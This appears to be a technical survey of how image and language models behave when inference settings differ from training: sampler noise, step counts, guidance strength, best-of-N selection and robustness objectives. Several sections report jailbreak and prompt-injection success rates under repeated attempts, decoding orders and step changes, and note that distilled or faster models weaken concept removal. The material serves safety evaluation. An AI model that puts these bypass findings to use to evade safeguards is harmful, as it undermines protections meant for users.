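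Developers of image models usually run reinforcement learning with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, because the training has to compare several different images for the same prompt and calculate how probable each step was. Users mostly run a sampler that adds none, because it is faster and more consistent. This deliberate mismatch is larger than the one between training and inference engines in language models, which software differences cause unintentionally.

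### Why both samplers should give the same images

The sampler without fresh noise follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

dx/dt = v(x, t)

Here x is the noisy image, t runs from pure noise to the finished picture, and v is the direction that the network predicts. The sampler with fresh noise follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dx = [v(x, t) + (σ²/2) · ∇log p_t(x)] dt + σ dW

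The term σ dW is random noise of strength σ, and p_t is the distribution of noisy images at time t. The gradient ∇log p_t, called the score, points toward more probable noisy images. The sampler can calculate it from the same network's output.

The added noise spreads the images out, and the added pull along the score draws them back by the same amount. Suppose the values at some moment follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the score at x is −x. If we ignore v and take a short step in which the noise has variance 0.02, the pull multiplies every value by 0.99, which lowers the variance to 0.9801, and the noise raises it to 1.0001. The remaining error vanishes as the steps get shorter. *EditScore* (2025) derives the general result from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under drift and noise.

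Only the distribution is the same. Individual images still differ between the two samplers, even from the same starting noise.

### Why fine-tuning can separate them

A preference reward rates only the finished image, much as RLHF rates only replies generated by the procedure used in training. Fine-tuning can therefore change the network's output at intermediate noise levels in any way that leads to a highly rated image. The new output may not equal the score (the gradient of the log density) of the new intermediate distributions, and if it doesn't, the pull and the noise no longer cancel. In the example above, a pull half as strong would leave a variance of 1.01 after one step, and the error would build up over many steps.

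*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how much reward is lost when the sampler changes after fine-tuning. The parameter η sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds, with η = 0 for the deterministic sampler and η = 1 for the standard stochastic one. The network's score estimate enters the sampler with weight (1 + η²)/2, so a change to that estimate moves the image twice as much at η = 1 as at η = 0.

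They define the reward gap as the difference in average reward between the two samplers, using the same fine-tuned weights:

Δ_η = |E[r(ODE image)] − E[r(SDE image)]|

### A case with an exact answer

Sheng and colleagues first replace images with single numbers so they can calculate the gap exactly. The data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sampling starts from noise with standard deviation T, where T is the time horizon of the process. The reward is −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. Fine-tuning can adjust only one parameter, which shifts the point the sampler pulls samples toward.

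With a KL penalty of β, the best setting gives the stochastic sampler a mean of m = 1/(1 + β/2). The deterministic sampler, run with the same setting, has a mean of

m · [1 − (1 + T²)^(−1/2)] / [1 − (1 + T²)^(−(1 + η²)/2)]

This is slightly below m. Both samplers pull toward the same point, but the deterministic one pulls more weakly and gets less of the way there. Starting from more noise gives both samplers longer to approach that point, so the difference shrinks. Sheng and colleagues prove that, for T of at least 1,

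Δ_η ≤ 1/(2T) + terms that shrink faster than 1/T

For example, β = 2 makes the leading term of the gap as large as possible. With this β, η = 1 and T = 10, the stochastic sampler has a mean of 0.500 and an average reward of −1.250, and the deterministic sampler has a mean of 0.455 and an average reward of −1.287. The gap of 0.037 is within the bound of 0.05. The untuned model's reward is about −2, so the deterministic sampler keeps about 95% of the improvement. At T = 100, the gap is 0.005.

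In a related model that holds the total variance constant as it adds noise, the gap shrinks much faster, roughly as e^(−T²/2). Sheng and colleagues also give a lower bound of about 1 − 1/(2T) on the improvement that the deterministic sampler keeps, but their own formulas contradict this bound when the KL penalty is large. In the example above, the improvement is 0.71, and it can't exceed about 0.75 however large T is.

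The example is reassuring partly because it is so simple. In the example, fine-tuning can only shift the whole path, but in a real network it can change the path differently at each noise level and for each image.

### A bound for real networks

The general bound allows for arbitrary changes, but it is much looser. It rests on three assumptions:

- The network's output changes at most L times as much as its input.
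- The average squared size of that output never exceeds A.
- The reward changes at most L_r times as much as the image.

With time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Sheng and colleagues prove that

Δ_η ≤ L_r · C · max(η, η²) · √(1 + A)

The constant C depends on L and on the noise schedule. The bound goes to zero as η does, which supports training with little noise to keep the gap small. But C grows exponentially with L in the proof, so the bound could be very large for a large network. The bound also applies equally to an ideal pretrained model, whose true gap is zero, so it doesn't show how much of a gap fine-tuning creates.

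### How much reward survives in practice

Sheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open image model, with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method. The reward came from ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. The untuned model scored 0.32, and the table shows scores after 200 training steps.

| Training noise η | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
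|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Measured from a baseline of 0.32, the deterministic sampler kept 87% of the gain at η = 1.0 and 85% at η = 1.2. More noise during training helped both samplers up to a point, probably because the images generated in training were more varied. When PickScore, another model of human preferences, supplied the reward, the noise level hardly mattered. The deterministic sampler's score rose from 20.69 to between 21.10 and 21.17 at all three levels.

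These percentages probably understate how well the gains carry over, because the two samplers already differed before fine-tuning. In a separate evaluation, the untuned model scored 0.54 with the stochastic sampler and 0.38 with the deterministic one. After tuning at η = 1.2, the scores were 1.03 and 0.92, so the deterministic sampler gained 0.54 and the stochastic one 0.49. On a more varied set of prompts, the gains were 0.74 and 0.70. Most of the gap in these tests evidently comes from the untuned model, whose imperfect estimates, along with the limited number of steps, keep the samplers from matching.

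The gap between samplers did not always narrow with training, although Sheng and colleagues summarize their results that way. In a longer run with PickScore as the reward, the ImageReward gap fell from 0.160 to 0.020 over 1,400 steps, but the PickScore gap started at 0.115 and then moved between 0.090 and 0.178 without a clear trend. Training collapsed shortly afterward, and the PickScore gap jumped to 0.907 in favor of the stochastic sampler. A developer who watched only the training images, which come from the stochastic sampler, would have underestimated the damage to the images users see.

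The gap between samplers can also reverse. Sheng and colleagues tuned the newer FLUX.1 model with MixGRPO, which adds noise during only some steps. At η = 1.2, the deterministic sampler consistently scored higher on ImageReward than the mixed sampler used in training.

### Training on 10 steps and running on 40

Step count is the other major difference between training and use. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, on images made in 10 steps, then evaluated it at its default of 40. Accuracy on GenEval, which checks the number, color and position of objects, rose from 63% to 95%. Accuracy at drawing requested text rose from 59% to 92%, and PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31 in a run that used it as the reward.

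To find out whether the shorter process hurt the results, they also trained with 40 steps. Cutting the number to 10 made training more than four times as fast on all three tasks and did not lower the final reward. Cutting it further to 5 brought no consistent speedup and sometimes slowed training. Training with 10 steps probably works because a rough image already shows how many objects there are and where they are, so the reward can still rank the images correctly.

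Their KL penalty may also help the gains carry over, because it penalizes the squared difference between the tuned and original directions v at every step and so constrains the path as well as the final image. But the comparison of step counts didn't use this penalty, so the gains can evidently survive a change from 10 to 40 steps without it.

This is good evidence for users who take more sampling steps than the developer did in training. Liu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show what happens when a user takes fewer steps to save time, such as running a model tuned at 40 steps with only 10.

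The accuracy of the training sampler matters too. *PRECISE* (2026) reports that existing stochastic samplers can depart from the flow model's own process because they add too much noise at each step or follow rules that don't guarantee the right distribution. A corrected sampler matched the best scores of earlier ones with 13.1% to 53.2% less training time.

### Training closer to the deterministic sampler

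Another approach is to remove most or all of the fresh noise from training. He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, use only the deterministic sampler and get variety from the starting noise. For each prompt they take one starting noise ε and make 12 slightly different versions:

ε_i = √(1 − s²) · ε + s · δ_i

Each δ_i is fresh noise, and s controls how much the versions differ. The deterministic sampler turns each version into an image. Training then moves one image's path toward those of high-scoring neighbors and away from those of low-scoring ones.

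He et al. tuned FLUX.1-dev with three rewards, including ImageReward, and also scored the results with UnifiedReward, which they had not trained on. MixGRPO-Flash is a faster version of MixGRPO.

| Method | Steps per training image | Seconds per iteration | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | – | 1.131 | 3.211 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 238 | 1.604 | 3.257 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 142 | 1.571 | 3.262 |
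| Neighbor GRPO | 16 | 106 | 1.643 | 3.324 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 45 | 1.640 | 3.334 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 8 | 129 | 1.409 | 3.148 |

With 25 steps, deterministic training was faster than MixGRPO but scored about the same, which suggests that the mismatch between samplers was not lowering reward much. The advantage was clearer with fewer steps, because a deterministic process allows more accurate solvers, which keep eight-step images usable. In a test with 46 people, raters preferred the new method's images to those of one baseline 72% of the time and to those of another 61% of the time.

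In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) generate two images from the same starting noise and replace only about 0.25% of the noise at each step, which changes details but usually preserves the layout. Training then bends both paths in the direction from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method reached a chosen reward 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 40 training steps and 5 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 10.

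They also made one of the two paths fully deterministic to test whether the remaining noise did any harm. The best score on an independent test of how well images match their prompts was 84.02, compared with 84.25 when both paths had noise. Most of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from better updates. Replacing only Flow-GRPO's stochastic sampler with a more accurate one had already raised its best score from 79.56 to 82.94.

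*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) avoids the random sampler differently, by treating fine-tuning as steering a deterministic process. A shortened version of the calculation cut the time per update on FLUX.2-Klein from 345 seconds to 32 seconds.

### Changing the guidance strength

Users of image models can also change the guidance strength, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. The usual method runs the network once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, then exaggerates the difference by a factor w:

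v_guided = v(∅) + w · [v(c) − v(∅)]

McAllister and colleagues tuned models at guidance strengths (w) of 1, 2 and 4.5. Guidance strength made a large difference to the results before tuning, but the gap narrowed during training. Preference training had apparently taught the network some of what guidance normally adds. However, they tested each model at the strength used to train it, so these results can't show whether gains made at one strength survive at another.

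Preference training can also tune sampler settings. *D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the spacing of the steps and the guidance at each step. Training treats images that the current settings produce with more steps as better than those they produce with fewer. The method works well at low step counts, which shows that the same weights can produce images of quite different quality depending on the sampler settings.

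### Do removed concepts stay removed?

To stop an image model from drawing a chosen subject, developers often edit its weights, a technique called concept removal. ESD and EraseAnything are two such methods. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tested whether the effect depends on the number of sampling steps. They generated five images for each of 1,000 prompts for sexually explicit content and checked them with two automatic detectors. The next table gives the percentage of images that each detector flagged.

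| Model | Steps | NudeNet | SD-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 → 16 | 24.3 → 24.9 | 54.2 → 55.7 |
| FLUX Dev | 50 → 16 | 25.6 → 28.1 | 61.1 → 61.2 |
| SD3.5 Large with ESD | 28 → 16 | 8.2 → 8.6 | 38.9 → 40.7 |
| FLUX Dev with EraseAnything | 50 → 16 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 45.5 → 48.6 |

All eight rates rose, but most of the increases are small, and some could be due to chance. The last row is the most worrying, because NudeNet flagged over 20% more images after the cut to 16 steps. The model with the concept removed still produced far fewer flagged images than the original did at either setting. When the measure is whether at least one of five images was flagged, two of the eight comparisons show a slight decrease.

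Ziv and Sharif also tested a wider range of step counts on a single suggestive prompt. They used a model that compares images with text to measure how closely the images matched the idea of nudity. The average similarity rose by about 9% when they cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 8. One prompt is weak evidence, but the change is in the same direction as in the larger test.

The differences were larger for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a slower "teacher" model in one to four steps. Distillation changes the weights, so switching to a distilled model isn't purely a change of inference procedure, but users may see it as one because developers offer these models as faster replacements. The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged. SD3.5 Turbo is the distilled version of SD3.5 Large, and Ziv and Sharif made FLUX SCFM from FLUX Dev themselves.

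| Removal method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX Dev | FLUX SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 |

The distilled models were less safe in every row, but they also started from higher rates, so Ziv and Sharif's conclusion that removal methods are much less effective on them is only partly true. EraseAnything was much weaker after distillation, cutting the rate by 39% in SD3.5 Large but by only 7% in SD3.5 Turbo. ESD was nearly as effective after distillation, cutting the rate by 78% in FLUX Dev and 74% in FLUX SCFM. UCE, the weakest method on most of these models, cut the rate slightly more in SD3.5 Turbo than in its teacher.

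Ziv and Sharif offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that heavily distilled models are more sensitive to small changes in their weights, which could make further training unstable. The same small change altered SD3.5 Turbo's predictions about 2.3 times as much as its teacher's. But sensitivity can't explain the results for FLUX SCFM, which was hardly more sensitive than FLUX Dev. The second explanation is that distillation builds guidance into the weights and so distorts the difference between v(c) and v(∅), which ESD and similar methods use to locate the concept.

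Fitting the removal method to the distilled model helps. Ziv and Sharif's method, DICE, builds its training examples the way distillation does and keeps other outputs close to the distilled model's. It reduced the NudeNet rate to 4.6% in FLUX Schnell, another few-step model, while the earlier methods they tried left it at 16.1% or higher.

Tests of removed concepts under other types of sampler or other guidance strengths appear to be lacking. There is some reason to expect guidance to matter. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish removal that makes a concept less likely from removal that only interferes with the model's guidance. ESD trains the network so that, for a prompt c naming the concept,

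v(c) = v(∅) − k · [v_old(c) − v_old(∅)]

where v_old is the original network and k sets the strength of removal. Putting this into the guidance formula gives v(∅) − w · k · [v_old(c) − v_old(∅)], so a higher guidance strength pushes the image further from the concept. A user who lowers w would weaken that push without reversing it. This holds only for prompts that the training covered and if v(∅) stays unchanged, so it is no substitute for a test.

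### Refusal in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models also work by removing noise. The model starts with a reply that is all blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions, and leaves the rest blank for the next step. After safety training, a user can still change the number of steps and the order in which the model fills the blanks.

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured how often jailbreak attempts succeeded under different orders. The next table shows the success rates, in percent, against two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The attempts used PAIR and ReNeLLM, two automated methods of rewording harmful requests.

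| Order of filling blanks | LLaDA, PAIR | LLaDA, ReNeLLM | Dream, PAIR | Dream, ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3 | 51.9 | 19.4 | 49.4 |
| Most confident first | 76.3 | 56.3 | 11.3 | 40.6 |
| Least uncertain (entropy) first | 75.0 | 53.1 | 18.8 | 50.0 |
| Random | 73.1 | 58.1 | 11.3 | 11.9 |

Generation order made little difference to LLaDA, which was easy to jailbreak in every case. It mattered more for Dream, where the ReNeLLM attack succeeded four times as often from left to right as in random order. When Jeung and colleagues made Dream write from right to left, success rates fell to almost zero because the model mostly produced end-of-text markers. Random order may damage its replies in a similar way, so the lower success rate may not mean that Dream refuses better.

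Safety training in these models mainly affects the early decoding steps, as well as the early token positions. Jeung and colleagues compared LLaDA's aligned versions with its base model and found that their predictions differed strongly in the first few steps and much less later, in all three decoding orders they examined. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language models, where the differences were concentrated in the opening tokens.

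One remedy trains the model on harmful replies with random positions blanked out, teaching it to put an end-of-text marker in each blank. Random blanks can resemble any stage of generation in any order. In the standard tests, where the model fills its most confident positions first, the average success rate over five kinds of attack fell from 60.2% to 6.8% for LLaDA and from 40.2% to 2.8% for Dream. PAIR still succeeded more often against the retrained LLaDA when it generated from left to right (22.5%) than in the standard order (12.5%), so a test in one order can understate the risk in another.

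Reply length is also a setting in these models, since the user chooses how many blanks to start with. Jeung and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded less often against the original LLaDA-1.5 when replies were shorter. After ordinary refusal training, the relation between length and success became irregular, and at 256 tokens the trained model was easier to jailbreak than the original.

Direct evidence on step count is missing. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that signs of refusal are concentrated in the early steps and at the start of the reply, and that the tokens a model fixes early strongly shape whether the reply is safe. Its method lowered attack success rates without any training by fixing refusal tokens early when they kept appearing. Fewer steps could therefore improve safety, because the model would fix more of its reply while the refusal signal is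 strong, but they could also reduce it, because the model would choose many tokens at once without seeing how they fit together. Running the same harmful requests at several step counts would test this with little compute.

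## What happens when many samples are drawn and one is kept?

Keeping one of many samples can turn a model's rare replies into its usual ones. A model that nearly always refuses can still comply if a user retries often enough. An operator who keeps the reply that a reward model scores highest gets better answers at first, but with too many samples, the reward model's mistakes determine which reply is kept. Training can prepare a model for either kind of selection, but a model suited to one can be poorly suited to the other.

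Best-of-N selection improves a model's output without retraining. A passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* describes Anthropic researchers' experiments with similar methods, which sample several independent lines of thought and choose among them by majority vote, with a second model, or with a learned score. Both best-of-N and worst-of-N, which is used to represent a persistent attacker, need random sampling because greedy decoding would give N nearly identical replies.

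### How failures add up over many tries

If each reply to a prompt has the same chance p of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, 100 tries give the 63% chance of a failure mentioned earlier. With p = 0.1%, they give about 10%.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for one prompt when the weights and settings stay fixed and every try uses a new random seed. The formula can still be badly wrong for a whole test set, because p differs between prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one failure for three test sets, each with an average failure rate of 1% per try.

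| Tries | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | Rates vary widely | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 63 | 22 | 1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9 | 37 | 1 |

The failure rates in the middle column follow a Beta distribution (a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. About two-thirds of the prompts in that column fail less than once in 1,000 tries.

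Real data look most like the middle column. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts. The formula held for each prompt, but the success rate averaged over prompts approached 100% much more slowly, following a power law in the number of tries. A small group of very resistant prompts caused the slowdown. Llama 3 8B was an exception because it had no such group, and every prompt eventually succeeded against it.

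The same slowdown appears in tests of prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks got through Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Success also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

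Because the curve depends on how failure rates vary, a small test can predict a larger one only if it estimates that variation. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to the results of n tries per prompt and extrapolate:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

S is the share of prompts on which the attacker succeeds at least once, and α is the first Beta parameter. A small α means that many prompts are very resistant, so risk grows slowly. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per prompt to predict the rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Plugging each prompt's observed rate into the simple formula gave an error of 12.04 points, because that method assumes that if the attacker never succeeds on a prompt in 100 tries, it never will.

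The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of samples drawn. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often by the 15th. A test with one reply per prompt can therefore rank the less threatening method higher.

Failures accumulate even if nobody retries, since a popular model answers millions of different prompts. If prompt i has failure rate p_i, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − p_i). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated these rates on small sets of prompts and extrapolated from the highest rates to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer can use forecasts this precise as a warning of a problem, but not to certify that a model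 is safe.

### What selection does to the distribution

To describe selection exactly, Balashankar and colleagues replace the reward with a percentile. The calibrated reward C(x, y) is the probability that reply y scores higher than a random reply from the same policy to the same prompt, with ties counting half. If ties are negligible, the two procedures produce these distributions:

best-of-N: N · C(x, y)^(N−1) · π(y | x)

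worst-of-N: N · (1 − C(x, y))^(N−1) · π(y | x)

Best-of-N keeps a reply if the other N − 1 all score lower. If C is the probability that a single draw scores lower, this happens with probability C^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the one kept, so best-of-N multiplies the reply's original probability by N × C^(N−1). Best-of-4 therefore makes the top reply four times as likely and the median reply half as likely. Worst-of-4 does the reverse, making the bottom reply four times as likely.

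Whether best-of-N helps safety depends on what the reward model measures. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If the reward model scores refusals higher, best-of-4 complies only when all four replies do, or 0.01% of the time. If the reward model measures only helpfulness and scores compliant answers higher, best-of-4 selects the least safe of the four replies and complies 34% of the time.

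Selection can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A always gives replies worth 6 points, while policy B gives 9 points 30% of the time and 4 points otherwise.

| Procedure | A's average | B's average | B beats A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 6 | 5.5 | 30 |
| Best-of-4 | 6 | 7.8 | 76 |
| Worst-of-4 | 6 | 4.04 | 0.8 |

A developer who compared single samples would choose A, although B is better for users who receive the best of four. Under worst-of-4, A is far better, because B almost always gives at least one bad reply.

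### Training for the procedure

InfAlign, the method of Balashankar and colleagues, trains for the comparison that matters in deployment. Its inference-time win rate, W_T(π ≻ π_ref), is the probability that a reply from T(π) scores higher than one from T(π_ref), again with ties counting half. Both policies go through the same procedure T. The objective is to

maximize W_T(π ≻ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

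This looks harder than ordinary RLHF, but they prove that for any T there is some transformed reward R for which ordinary RLHF has the same solution. The proof takes the best policy π* and defines R(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Putting this R into the closed form for the RLHF optimum gives back π*. Finding R this way would require already knowing π*.

A second theorem describes R without assuming that π* is known. If T(π) changes smoothly with π, the solution satisfies two coupled equations:

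π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

R(x, y) = ∂W_T(π ≻ π_ref) / ∂π(y | x), evaluated at π = π*

The second equation sets a reply's reward to how much the inference-time win rate would rise if that reply became slightly more likely. Each equation depends on the other, so one could alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward. For a real language model, this would require summing over every possible reply, and the process isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy. With greedy decoding, small changes in π usually leave the output unchanged, so the derivative is zero and provides no training signal.

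The practical version has three steps:

1. **Calibrate.** For each training prompt, draw K replies from the reference model. A new reply's calibrated reward is the share of these that it beats.
2. **Transform.** Apply a function Φ, chosen to suit the procedure, to the calibrated reward.
3. **Run RLHF.** Train with Φ(C) in place of the original reward, using any standard algorithm.

Calibration spreads the rewards of the reference model's replies evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model. This let Balashankar and colleagues compare transformations for best-of-N and worst-of-N on a toy model, where each reply is a number between 0 and 1, before training anything large.

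When the coupled equations were solved numerically on the toy model, simple exponentials came close to the best solution. For best-of-4, a good choice is Φ(u) = e^(10u). Moving a reply from the 90th percentile to the top then increases Φ about 55 times as much as moving one from the 50th to the 60th. Mediocre replies do little harm because the user will probably never see them, so training should concentrate on producing some excellent ones.

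For worst-of-4, a good choice is Φ(u) = −e^(−10u). Moving a reply from the bottom to the 10th percentile gains 63% of the available reward, while improvement above the median adds almost nothing. Training should concentrate on removing the worst replies because an attacker sees only the worst of the four.

### How much InfAlign gains

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with PaLM 2 models, drawing K = 100 replies per prompt for calibration. They used Anthropic's dialogue datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a dataset of Reddit posts for summarization. They compared the method with RLHF using the uncalibrated reward, the preference-training method IPO, and BonBon and BOND, which train a model to imitate best-of-N in a single sample. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies.

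| Task | Procedure | Largest gain over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-4 | 3% |
| Summarization | Best-of-4 | 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-4 | 5% |

These are gains in inference-time win rate at a similar KL divergence from the reference model. Balashankar and colleagues also tried best-of-2 and best-of-32 on helpfulness. The transformation e^(5u) worked better than e^(10u) for best-of-2, as the toy model had predicted. Both transformations beat the baselines at every N tested, so a developer doesn't need to know N exactly.

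Some of the improvement probably comes from calibration alone. With a single sample and no further transformation, the calibrated reward already did better than the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched the best of them on summarization. The judge is also imperfect, since it agreed with human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time.

The harmlessness result is little evidence of how the model would hold up against an attacker who tries hundreds of times. With K = 100, calibration can't distinguish a reply at the bottom 1% from one at the bottom 0.01%, and −e^(−10u) gives both nearly the same reward. Training against rare failures would require many more samples or a way to search for bad replies directly. A better win rate on harmlessness also doesn't necessarily mean a higher refusal rate, which the paper did not report.

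InfAlign does not produce one policy that is good under every procedure. The trade-off is easy to calculate on the calibrated scale, as two policies with a KL divergence of about 0.29 nats from the reference model show. One never gives replies from the worst quarter of the reference model's range. The other gives replies from the best quarter 61% of the time, compared with 25% for the reference model. The table shows their win rates against the reference model, in percent.

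| Policy | One sample | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the worst quarter | 62.5 | 58 | 84 |
| Favors the best quarter | 68 | 73 | 68 |

Both transformations improve on the reference model in every column, but neither is best in all of them. A developer could perhaps use one for harmful requests and the other for ordinary ones. Balashankar and colleagues optimized helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so their experiments don't show how well a combined policy would work.

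### When larger N selects the reward model's errors

The discussion so far assumes the reward is correct. A real reward model sometimes gives a bad reply a high score, and best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring reply whatever the reason for its score. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are excellent, but one in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else.

| N | Excellent reply returned (%) | Nonsense returned (%) |
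|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 1.0 |
| 44 | 95 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 90 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 63 |

Quality peaks at N = 44 samples. The last column follows the same formula as repeated jailbreak attempts because, at large N, the operator is in effect attacking the reward model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples and R_max the highest possible reward. Let κ measure how much a good comparison policy relies on replies that are rare in the sampled model. Once N is large enough, the loss in true reward relative to the comparison policy is at most a constant times

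R_max · κ · log(R_max / ε) / N + ε · √N

The first term falls as N grows, because more draws make a good reply more likely. The second term rises with N, because best-of-N can make a rare, overrated reply up to N times as likely. Even with the best N, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3). The best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε, which is smaller than ε^(2/3) when the reward model is accurate.

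Their alternative method, inference-time pessimism, gives each reply a weight that grows only linearly with its score above a threshold, then samples according to those weights. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favors high-scoring replies, so drawing more samples doesn't strengthen that preference. The next table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on grade-school math problems, as a percentage of its original accuracy, with up to 8,192 samples per problem.

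| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion weights | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than a single sample. With the two largest reward models, it still gave clear gains at 8,192 samples and did about as well as the cautious method. Over-optimization therefore limits best-of-N, but a good reward model can push that limit well beyond the number of samples most operators could practically draw.

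### Is best-of-N near optimal after all?

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, measured the wrong thing. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons and judge the results by win rate, so the new analysis measures the reward model's error by how often it misranks a random pair of replies, and the outcome by win rate against the reference model. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do much worse.

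The two results are compatible because win rate counts every loss equally, whether the reply is disastrous or slightly disappointing. That is sensible for summaries or casual conversation but a poor measure of safety, where a rare reply may do most of the harm. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the two measures agree, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-N is near optimal.

Sriraman and Block still find that quality falls when N is too large. Their remedy is to draw N replies, keep the top 1/M of them, and return one of those at random. In the example with the nonsense replies, choosing at random from the top 5% (M = 20) would return an excellent reply about 98% of the time at N = 1,000, compared with 37% for best-of-N. Drawing more samples does no harm with this method, but M needs tuning because at M = 1,000 the top group would be mostly nonsense.

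*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects a reply for each prompt. The paper's analysis favors best-of-N when very high scores are rare and a more cautious rule when many replies score near the maximum. The method uses the sampled scores to estimate which case applies, and it outperformed fixed rules across a range of models on math, multiple-choice and preference tasks.

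The right N or M is still hard to choose in advance because it depends on the reward model's error. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes that theoretical work usually takes that error as given. An operator has to estimate it by checking selected replies against human judgment, at the N that users will get.

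## Can a model be trained so that its behavior holds across procedures?

Training can make refusal hold up much better under one change the developer expects, usually quantization. There is little evidence that the protection extends to other changes. Most published methods also have not been tested for over-refusal, so part of their gain could come from models refusing more requests of every kind.

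### Three objectives

Let L(θ, T) be the loss of a model with weights θ when it runs under procedure T. For refusal, the loss could be the share of harmful requests that the model answers plus the share of harmless ones that it refuses. A developer can then minimize any of these:

one known procedure: L(θ, T)

the average over a set: Σ_i w_i · L(θ, T_i), with weights w_i that add up to 1

the worst in the set: max_i L(θ, T_i)

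They can favor different models. Suppose three candidates make the wrong decision on the following percentages of test prompts.

| Model | 16-bit, greedy | 16-bit, T = 1 | 4-bit, T = 1 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A developer who cares only about greedy decoding at 16 bits would choose A. B has the best unweighted average, and C has the best worst case. But if 90% of users ran the model greedily at 16 bits and 5% used each of the other procedures, A would have the best average, 2.5% compared with 4.3% for B.

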